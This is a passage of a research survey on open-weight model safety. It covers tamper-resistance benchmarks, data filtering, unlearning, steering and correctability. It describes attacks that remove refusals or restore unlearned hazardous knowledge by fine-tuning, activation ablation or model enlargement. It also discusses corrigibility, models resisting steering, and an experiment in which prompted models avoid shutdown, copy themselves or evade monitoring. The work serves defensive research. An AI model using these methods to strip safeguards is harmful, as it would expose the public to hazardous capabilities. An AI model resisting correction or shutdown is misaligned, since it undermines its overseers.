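Suppose two models keep an ability of 0.6 throughout, while their safety eventually drops from 0.75 to 0.35. If the drop comes after 400 of the 500 steps, the average is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35), or about 0.40. If it comes after 100 steps, the average is about 0.26. Both models end in the same state, but the attacker needs four times as much training to break the first. Multiplying ability by safety at each step also keeps a model from scoring high if it is safe but useless early on and capable but unsafe later.

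TAR came last of the eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the paper's text. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average ability was only 0.144.

The TAR model appears to have been malfunctioning. Its safety score of 0.917 means it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, while guessing among four options would give 25%. It probably failed to give a valid choice much of the time, which would fit the formatting errors that Hossain and colleagues found. Low accuracy of this kind doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

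Latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its activations, scored highest among the defences, at 0.321. The undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, and changing one training setting in the attack on it shifted its score by 0.022. The 0.005 advantage is therefore too small to count as evidence that the defence works, especially as the defended model came from the slightly older Llama 3 release.

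The measure also gives a high safety score at every step to a model that never learned much biology, even if the model has no resistance to tampering. The top-ranked model, a small one from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, has no special tamper defence, and Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen training data may explain its result. Reporting how far safety falls from its starting point, alongside the combined score, would help distinguish tamper resistance from a lack of biology knowledge.

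### Why the claims shrink

Published claims about tamper resistance have tended to shrink when revised or tested by others. The first version of the TAR paper, from August 2024, claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. The version published in 2025 lowered this to hundreds. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best result in tests by other groups was several hundred.

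One cause is that results depend on seemingly minor details. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and representation noising in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the original test set-ups made both defences much less effective. Some results contradicted the claims of durability. Random variation between training runs, which Fraser and colleagues measured, adds to the uncertainty.

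Another cause is that researchers typically choose a set of attacks, improve the defence until it resists them and then publish, whereas real attackers can see the finished defence and adapt to it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) say in *One Step to the Side* that most tests of recent defences against malicious fine-tuning use fixed attacks that are not adapted to the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR, which is better practice, but they were still testing their own method.

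Outside tests can also underrate a defence, because its published default settings may not suit every model. The defences that Hossain and colleagues tuned outperformed the default versions against weak attacks but not strong ones. Testers also revise their conclusions. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defence, while the final version concludes that current defences largely fail.

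### What a fair test needs

A fair test requires the tester to state how much data, computing and skill the attacker could use. Without that information, calling a model "tamper-resistant" means little if, as Casper and colleagues hold, enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard. Within those limits, the attacker should be free to search for good settings and tailor attacks to the defence. The defender should be able to tune the defence for the model, but must not change it once the attacks begin.

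Tests of a safeguard should cover attacks through prompts, activations and weights, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends, because an attacker will use whichever is easiest. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times greater than in normal use. Testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Tampering can reveal worse behaviour, so Che and colleagues recommend it for evaluating models generally, not only those with public weights.

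Testers should report the most harmful result as well as the average, repeat runs with different random seeds and say how many attempts count towards one success. If an attacker gets 96 tries at each request against the defended model, the attacker should also get 96 tries against the undefended model used for comparison.

TamperBench's 10% cap is based on comparing a tampered model's ability with that of the same model before the attack, which shows whether the attack damaged it. Testers also need to compare the defended model with the undefended one to see how much ability the defence itself removed for ordinary users. With TAR, the defended model scored 0.18 before the attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Testers should also check that the defended model still answers in the requested format, or they may mistake a broken model for a safe one.

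Finally, the test should measure whether the harmful answers would work. TamperBench scores how convincing an answer is, and the multiple-choice tests measure related knowledge, but neither shows that a tampered model can help someone carry out a dangerous task from start to finish. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b came closer, but they cost far more than a benchmark that any research group can run, so developers will probably publish most defences without such a test.

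## Does withholding dangerous knowledge work better than protecting refusal?

Steering and ablation can expose only what a model has already learned, so a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead of relying on refusal to protect it. The model could then stay easy to steer without exposing that knowledge.

For specialised scientific knowledge, the evidence mostly supports the argument that withholding works better than protecting refusal. But an attacker can still teach the model the missing facts or put them in the prompt, and many harmful behaviours require no special knowledge.

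### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier could then be used to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

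The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in the final phase. This discarded some harmless biology. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

A public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

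O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore any of the missing knowledge, so filtering also protects against accidental tampering.

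Another attack altered the models' activations, which comes closer to testing whether steering can restore missing knowledge. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed all the options, but not when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. They did not confirm this explanation, but it would fit the argument for filtering.

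### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Three hundred million tokens is a small amount of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing, if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect getting the data to be the main obstacle. The public test and its accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information.

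Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data are easy to get. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. Training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

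That cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The tests also measured prediction rather than whether a model could help someone cause harm. Still, filtering gives little lasting protection when the missing data are public and the model is cheap to train.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, and it takes much less compute than training a new model. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector while keeping its activations on other text roughly the same. The model then does badly on hazardous questions, but most of the knowledge is still recoverable.

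The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU-treated model's hazardous abilities. Removing certain directions from the activations, without changing any weights, brought its biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. So a linear intervention can restore suppressed knowledge, much as it can remove refusal.

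A model that behaves as if it has forgotten something may still retain it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's head start must therefore have come from its old weights.

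Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why knowledge returns so quickly. A model's activations on a subject vary mostly along a few dominant directions. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning reverses those changes first. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction is approximately:

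recovery = 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c is 0.01 and the attacker trains for 100 steps, relearning recovers about 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 3, but only 3% along one with a variance of 0.03. In the paper's measurements on a Llama model, recovery along the dominant directions was often above 90%.

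### Methods meant to make forgetting last

Xiao and colleagues used this result to aim unlearning at the minor directions. They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%. The retraining did not teach the tested facts directly, so a higher score would mostly reflect old knowledge coming back.

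The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions, in percent. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% in biology and 57.6% in cybersecurity.

| Method | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after relearning | Cybersecurity: after unlearning | Cybersecurity: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unlearning | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With an earlier technique that filters the weight updates | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
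| With that technique and minor directions | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The combined method kept the biology score close to chance after relearning and lowered the general knowledge score by less than a point. But most of the improvement came from the earlier technique. Without it, targeting minor directions reduced the biology score after relearning only from 58.8% to 57.5%. These are the developers' own results, and earlier methods resisted tampering less than claimed when other groups tested them.

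*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports another gain. After relearning from 60 examples, its model answered 36% of hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 63% for a model with ordinary unlearning. But a test with 60 examples is very weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker who can use thousands.

Lee and colleagues use a method that needs more computing. They train a model to unlearn the knowledge, damage the weights of a copy with random noise, and then train the copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise makes the old knowledge harder to recover but requires more training to repair the copy. On small language and arithmetic models, the strongest setting was as robust as perfect data filtering and used 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train from scratch. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The method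 could suit developers who already train smaller models to imitate larger ones.

Developers can also suppress knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much training on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about 1 billion parameters were as follows.

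| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Dangerous knowledge suppressed during pretraining took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover as knowledge that was only filtered out, up from three times in the smallest model. But that fine-tuning used only 2.09 million tokens, 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, and every model in the study regained the knowledge.

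These amounts are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. At the end of the longest attack, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one.

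### Can developers still control a filtered model?

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be bad at recognising when to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters after removing medical text from their training data. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. In the largest model, token removal left medical performance at the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document removal.

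Rathi and Radford then trained chat versions of these models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. An operator could make such a model refuse medical questions in general, but would find it harder to make it refuse questions about only one branch of medicine. The experiment used further training rather than steering vectors, so it supports the argument for filtering only indirectly.

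Some users, such as vaccine researchers, have a legitimate need for the withheld knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to keep it available to them. The method adds small modules to each layer and trains each module mainly on one subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. Deleting a module leaves a model that performs much like one trained without that subject. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and give trusted laboratories access to the complete model.

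The method performed similarly to data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and one training run could replace five. It did better than filtering when only half the training data had labels: on the removed subjects, the model performed at the level the unfiltered model reached after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. That is still a good deal of ability, and the fine-tuning attacks used only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later chat and safety training would weaken the separation.

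### When the model can look things up

Filtering removes facts but leaves the model able to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using the passages, but none of the defended models withstood fine-tuning combined with the passages.

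O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This defence is reasonable for a model that only repeats what it finds, but weaker for an agent that can run many searches, compare papers and explain how the results fit together, because that work takes time and expertise. Web browsing already contributed to the biology gains in OpenAI's worst-case study. Assembling data for fine-tuning is the main obstacle to undoing a filter, and agents may make that easier too.

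Removing dangerous knowledge from a model therefore protects less than it did when models mostly answered from memory, though how much less is unclear. The experiments on filtered models did not test whether they could piece together an answer from scattered and unreliable sources, which is far harder than reading one passage that contains it. Filtering should help most with information that is hard to find or restricted by its holders, so Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to dangerous data or to the models themselves.

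### Which harms still depend on refusal

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for such content, and found them not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm. They suggest that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a general tendency can emerge without any particular fact. A model that has learned ordinary language can write an insult even if its training data contained few insults. The same is probably true of harassment, simple scams and encouragement of self-harm.

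Casper and colleagues find that filtering has produced durable safeguards for whole fields of science or engineering but not for some narrower scientific topics. Results also depend on how much data a developer removes. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and cut several biology data sets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models were about equally good at biology and general tasks, so the reduction had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against stricter filtering, because important facts often appear in many documents and halving the data probably leaves most of those facts in.

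Anthropic had more success when it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, while preserving useful abilities. That still leaves the model with a good deal of hazardous knowledge, so a developer would want other safeguards too.

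Hacking is a harder case for withholding knowledge, because fixing a security flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, and both require programming skill. Removing enough data to prevent attacks could therefore make a model much less useful for defence and ordinary software work. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module does not settle this, because its data came from research papers and the tests measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could break into a system.

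Filtering can also remove knowledge that the public should have. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment techniques, warns that developers can use filtering to suppress any information they consider unwanted. A refusal at least shows users that the model is withholding something, whereas a filtered model may give a poor answer.

Detailed knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons is the best candidate for filtering, because few ordinary users need it and good training data on it are hard to assemble. Most of the evidence comes from biology and medicine, so the case for filtering chemical and nuclear knowledge is less certain. Open-weight models still depend on refusal for toxic content, fraud, most hacking and dangerous material that a user supplies.

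## Does resistance to tampering also block correction?

Tamper resistance blocks correction when a repair and an attack need the same change to the model. This mainly affects people who want a model to refuse less. Strengthening refusals or training on an unrelated task conflicts much less with tamper resistance. At least one defence still allows most harmless training, though it only delays harmful training.

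### The equal-access argument

The argument that the two conflict has three premises:

1. Everyone who holds a model's weights can perform the same operations on them.
2. The result depends on the weights and the operation, and nothing in either identifies who is editing the model or why.
3. Some corrections require the same operation as an attack.

If all three hold, a safeguard that makes the attack harder also makes those corrections harder.

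Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access to the same operations on it. For example, in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained an image generator to spoil its edits of any picture that carries a faint protective pattern, and then attacked this protection. The attack used the provider's own training procedure with a different target, so an ordinary infringer would have everything needed to carry it out.

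People who can perform the same operations on a model may have very different resources. A developer has the original training data, skilled staff and a large computing budget, while a hospital adapting the model may have one graphics processor. Tamper resistance makes editing harder for everyone, so a well-funded attacker may succeed where the hospital gives up.

Only some corrections need the same operation as an attack. Strengthening refusals moves a model in the opposite direction from an attack, so a safeguard against removing refusals need not prevent it, unless the safeguard works by hiding the direction that the operator needs. Reducing excessive refusals moves the model in the same direction as an attack. Even a careful correction of this kind can make a model easier to jailbreak, as Goyal and Daumé III's steering did.

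### Why correctability matters

Some flaws are discovered only after release, as GPT-4o's flattery was. Open-weight models also tend to have many contributors, and Casper and colleagues point out that any one of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model needs to train or edit the model to remove it. A safeguard that protected everything in the weights would protect the backdoor too. Kang and colleagues call tamper resistance dual-use because it can also preserve a bias or a restriction that users have good reason to remove.

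Developers and users often disagree about whether a refusal is excessive. A pharmacist may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal to prevent an overdose. If the model won't answer, the pharmacist will consider the refusal a fault, though the developer may consider it a safeguard. The disagreement is sharper over censorship. If a developer trains a model to avoid discussing a government's crimes, undoing that training is technically tampering, but many users would call it a correction. Examining the model's weights cannot settle who is right.

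An older worry is that an AI system might itself resist change. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid correction, because a changed version of it might no longer pursue that goal. They then tried to design a system that would shut down when somebody pressed a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

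Tamper resistance comes from how a model's weights respond to training, so a model can resist change without having any goals. But if a model did acquire a harmful goal, tamper resistance could help preserve it. Publishing the weights also complicates corrigibility, which gives the system's creators a special role. A model that accepted correction from anyone would be easy to misuse, but to accept it only from its creators, it would need some way of recognising them.

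Defenders of tamper resistance can point out that developers lose little by hardening an open-weight model, since they cannot correct downloaded copies anyway. But the benefits of correctability go mostly to other people. A hospital can repair its own copy, and a hosting company can repair one that serves thousands of customers. The developer can help by publishing a patch, as long as the model still allows users to apply it.

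This also means that the developer who decides to harden a model bears few of the drawbacks. When Kang and colleagues trained a model to keep its protection under attack, a standard measure of how faithfully it reproduced ordinary pictures fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels. Every user of the model would get this lower quality, including those who never wanted the protection.

### Models that recover from steering

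Some resistance to change appears without anyone deliberately training for it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain 38 everyday and academic topics while steering them towards an unrelated subject. They set the steering strength so that another AI model scored a model's first attempt at about 30 out of 100 on average.

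In 7.4% of 4,877 answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and started again while the steering was still on. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models improved in this way less than 1% of the time, and without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. In one case, steering towards body positions turned an explanation of probability into a discussion of standing, sitting and lying down. The second attempt explained probability much better but still included a stray reference to optics. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to watch for drifting off topic, the share of answers with a successful restart rose to 14.8%.

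A model can restart an answer without detecting the steering itself, because reading its own off-topic text can be enough. McKenzie and colleagues switched the steering off and had the model continue from the beginning of one of its off-topic answers. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved in about 95% of those.

How the model stays on topic afterwards is less clear. With the steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance on a separate scale, 30.4 when the researchers supplied a relevant opening, and 54.5 when the continuations followed the model's own correction. The preceding relevant text therefore explains only about half of the improvement.

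All of this steering was deliberately off-topic, and the researchers did not test the removal of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals still answers the user's question, so its text stays on topic and may contain nothing to prompt a restart. Many legitimate corrections, such as making a model less flattering, would also keep the answer on topic. McKenzie and colleagues count only restarts stated in the output, so a model could resist steering in other ways that their figures miss.

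If models did recover from safety-related steering, they would resist helpful and hostile steering alike because, as McKenzie and colleagues note, they cannot tell the two apart. At 3.8%, the effect would inconvenience an operator without giving much protection against an attacker. Editing the model can also weaken the effect. When the researchers switched off 26 features associated with self-correction, the rate fell to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not lower it. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction produced more restarts, but the restarts succeeded no more often than before.

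### Steering with opposite instructions

Hoscilowicz tested how far prompts alone could move a model toward or away from trying to preserve its power. The experiment used 76 scenarios in which a model could, for instance, try to avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short instruction that either encouraged or forbade this behaviour, and another AI model labelled the answers.

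A Qwen3 chat model with 30 billion parameters showed power-preserving behaviour in 81.69% of its answers with the encouraging instruction and 2.82% with the forbidding one. These percentages correspond to 58 and 2 answers out of 71, so five scenarios seem to be missing from the count.

The comparison with raw pretrained models is more informative.

| Qwen3 model | Encouraged | Forbidden | Difference |
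|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, raw | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 points |
| 4B, chat | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 points |
| 30B, raw | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 points |
| 30B, chat | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 points |

At both sizes, the chat version was easier to shift in either direction. Developers train models to follow instructions so that operators can control them, and the same training helps anyone else who writes the prompt control them. This fits the equal-access argument, although the experiment required only access to the prompt.

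The experiment is weaker evidence of how the models would normally behave, because it had no neutral condition. It also tested no linear interventions, so it is not evidence that adding or removing a direction would have a similar effect. Hoscilowicz asks whether more capable models become harder to control and finds no sign that they do. But the two chat models differed by only one answer under the forbidding instruction, and none of the scenarios involved a real attempt to retrain or shut down a model.

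### Resisting only harmful changes

The conflict would largely disappear if a safeguard could resist harmful training while leaving harmless training easy. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists trainability among its conditions for a good defence, meaning that a defended model should learn a harmless task in about as many steps as an undefended one. Otherwise, people with no bad intentions would have a strong reason to undo the defence. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) include the same requirement in their definition of an immunised model in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*.

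*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* has some of the clearest measurements. Its method, BECON, tries to place the model on a plateau where small changes to the weights barely improve its harmful answers. For a small training step, the loss changes by approximately:

change in loss = −η·‖g‖²

Here η is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Suppose η is 0.01, and the gradient has length 0.1 on harmful examples and 2 on harmless ones. One step lowers the loss by 0.0001 on the harmful examples and by 0.04 on the harmless ones, so training on harmless examples starts out 400 times as fast. BECON also makes the loss on harmful examples sharply curved in some directions and nearly flat in others, so a step small enough for the sharply curved directions makes little progress in the flat ones.

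The researchers tested BECON on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. After harmless further training, the defended model sorted film reviews by sentiment with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for an undefended model. It was better at sorting news by topic (88.5% against 84.1%) and worse at school mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%). In a related test, a model with ordinary refusal training scored only 12.2% on the mathematics, so the loss may come from safety training in general. BECON had other drawbacks before any further training, including a 4.6-point drop on a test of school science.

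Resistance to harmful training was much less durable. The table shows the percentage of answers that a moderation model classed as harmful after different amounts of training on harmful data alone.

| Defence | 5 passes through the data | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| Representation noising | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
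| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON worked very well against short attacks, but after 50 passes it was only slightly better than TAR. Its developers acknowledge that it slows harmful training without preventing it. The plateau surrounds the released weights, and enough training steps will move the model off it.

These results show that selective resistance is possible for a while, but the harmless tasks were easy cases because sorting film reviews has almost nothing in common with answering harmful requests. Correcting excessive refusals is a harder case because, like harmful training, it replaces refusals with answers. BECON learns what to resist from a set of harmful examples, so it would probably also slow down training on requests that closely resemble them. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), might ruin the model during such a correction, since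 it is designed to do so when somebody trains the model on harmful answers. The published results described here don't include a test of either defence on this kind of correction, so it remains unknown how selective they are where selectivity matters most.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an unselective defence called SpecDef, which rescales parts of a model so that the model's answers stay the same but further training fails. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Changing these weights to 2,000 and 0.003 gives the same result, 6 times the input. But adding 0.001 to the second weight now raises the output to 8 times the input, compared with 6.002 times with the original weights. Ordinary training steps therefore overshoot badly.

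When SpecDef was applied strongly enough to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training the model on harmful data broke down within about ten steps. Before any such training, applying SpecDef changed the model's scores on four tests of general ability by at most one point. The method also blocks training on harmless data, so a hospital, for example, could use the model but not adapt it.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can undo any defence of this type by enlarging the model. In a 360-million-parameter model with every layer defended, this took roughly four to ten times as many parameters, depending on the defence's strength. A legitimate user could undo the defence in the same way, with the same increase in parameters. They consider such methods useful against accidental damage but not against determined attackers, and blocking all further training is a serious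 drawback in a safeguard against accidents.

SpecDef should leave steering largely unaffected, because the rescaled model still computes the same function. Preserving linear control would let an operator correct the model with a steering vector even though retraining fails. It would also let an attacker remove the model's refusal direction, which is one of the attacks that requires the fewest resources.

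### A steerable original and a hardened release

A developer could keep an easily steered copy private and publish a hardened one. If someone reported a flaw, the developer would correct the private copy and release a new hardened version. Hardening can be quick. For example, SpecDef modifies ten layers of gpt-oss-20b in less than 15 seconds. The equal-access argument doesn't apply to this arrangement because only the developer has the easily steered copy.

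This protection depends on keeping the unprotected weights private. As with Truong's refusal aliases, anyone who has the unprotected weights can use them instead of the protected ones, so a single leak would permanently end the protection.

The published copy can also help people attack the private one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because they are monitored. If the developer also sells access to the private copy, attackers can practise on the hardened release, which closely resembles it.

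Under this option, downstream users mostly depend on the developer for corrections. They have to wait for the developer to agree that something is a flaw, which a developer that censored a model on purpose won't do. They may also have to redo their own adaptations on each new version. Strong attacks still defeat the protections on most hardened models, so users could lose the ability to modify a model while attackers keep it.

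### Keys and protected hardware

A developer could also publish one set of weights that does more for people who hold a secret key. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained models whose weights work in two arrangements. The published arrangement behaves like an ordinary model. The key lists pairs of components in different layers, and swapping the components in every pair produces a second model with extra abilities.

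Rearranging the parts of a computation can change its result. If one layer doubles a number and the next adds 3, an input of 5 gives 13. If the layers are swapped, it gives 16. In the experiments, the key rearranged about 5% of the weights. Both arrangements were trained on public text from the beginning. The keyed one was then also trained on the private material, with a penalty for changing how the public one behaved.

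The separation worked well in small models. A model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish only in the keyed arrangement. Another, with 180 million parameters, memorised 400 invented biographies, none of which the public arrangement could recall. When El Feghali and colleagues trained the public arrangement on half of the biographies, it still recalled nothing from the other half. Someone with 90% of the key also got almost nothing. But the researchers offer no cryptographic proof of security, and private training left statistical traces that partly revealed which components the key would swap. They have not shown that the method works in large models or against attackers who analyse activations.

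This scheme controls who can use certain abilities, but not who can change the model's behaviour. Anyone can still steer or fine-tune the public arrangement to remove its refusals. The key only limits what they gain by doing so, much as leaving out Roland and colleagues' virology module would. Reserving correction for people with the key would require the public arrangement to resist everyone else's edits, which is the tamper-resistance problem the key was meant to avoid.

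Keys also bring practical problems. *Locket* (2025) avoids secret credentials because people can share them without permission, and a developer could not cancel a leaked key for weights that people have already downloaded. In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) scrambles the model's last activation unless the user supplies the right key. That step is separate from the model's weights, so someone running their own copy could presumably skip it.

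Encryption could let people run a model without being able to read or edit it. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but Hoscilowicz notes that it is still orders of magnitude too slow for large language models. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work look at hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of a permitted calculation. Neither group tested any of these methods as a safeguard for a language model.

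Even if hardware protections against tampering worked, they would change who can correct the model. A developer could send out an authorised correction and have the hardware reject all others. A hospital running the model could keep its patient data on its own machines, but it could no longer look for a backdoor in the weights or repair one itself. The model would be downloadable without being open-weight in the usual sense.

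### Keeping the model on the provider's servers

Hosted access separates correction from tampering most reliably, because the provider can check who is asking before it changes anything. Hossain and colleagues point out that some defences work only under central control, including limits on how customers fine-tune a model and repairs made afterwards. Users of open-weight models can skip both.

Hosting also makes imperfect defences more useful. In a simulated fine-tuning service, a customer submitted 1,000 training examples, one fifth of them harmful. The Llama 2 model with BECON then gave harmful answers to 3.7% of malicious prompts, compared with 23.9% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The BECON model also did better at the mathematics the customer wanted it to learn. The same defence gave little protection when an attacker could train on harmful data without limit, so much of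 its value depends on someone limiting the training.

Customers can correct a hosted model only in ways the provider allows. A provider could offer steering controls to customers it has vetted, which would restore some of the freedom that open weights give. But the provider would have to decide which refusals count as excessive, and users who disagreed could not fix the model themselves. A hospital whose rules forbid sending patient data to outside servers could not use a hosted model with that data.

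## What should decide whether a steerable model is released openly?

The decision should depend mainly on how much more harm people could do with the model, once its refusals are removed, than they already can with other models. Ease of steering is a poor basis for the decision because attackers can remove the refusals of nearly every open-weight model with few resources, while models differ much more in their capabilities.

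### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If people can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applied this test to biology and concluded that the larger model would not significantly advance what open models can do there.

The answer depends on which existing models the new one is compared with. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic tested how often it could turn known browser flaws into working attacks. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3 added nothing new compared with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. GLM-5.3 was a much larger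 advance over earlier open models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, had outperformed the previous open leader but still failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 similar tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

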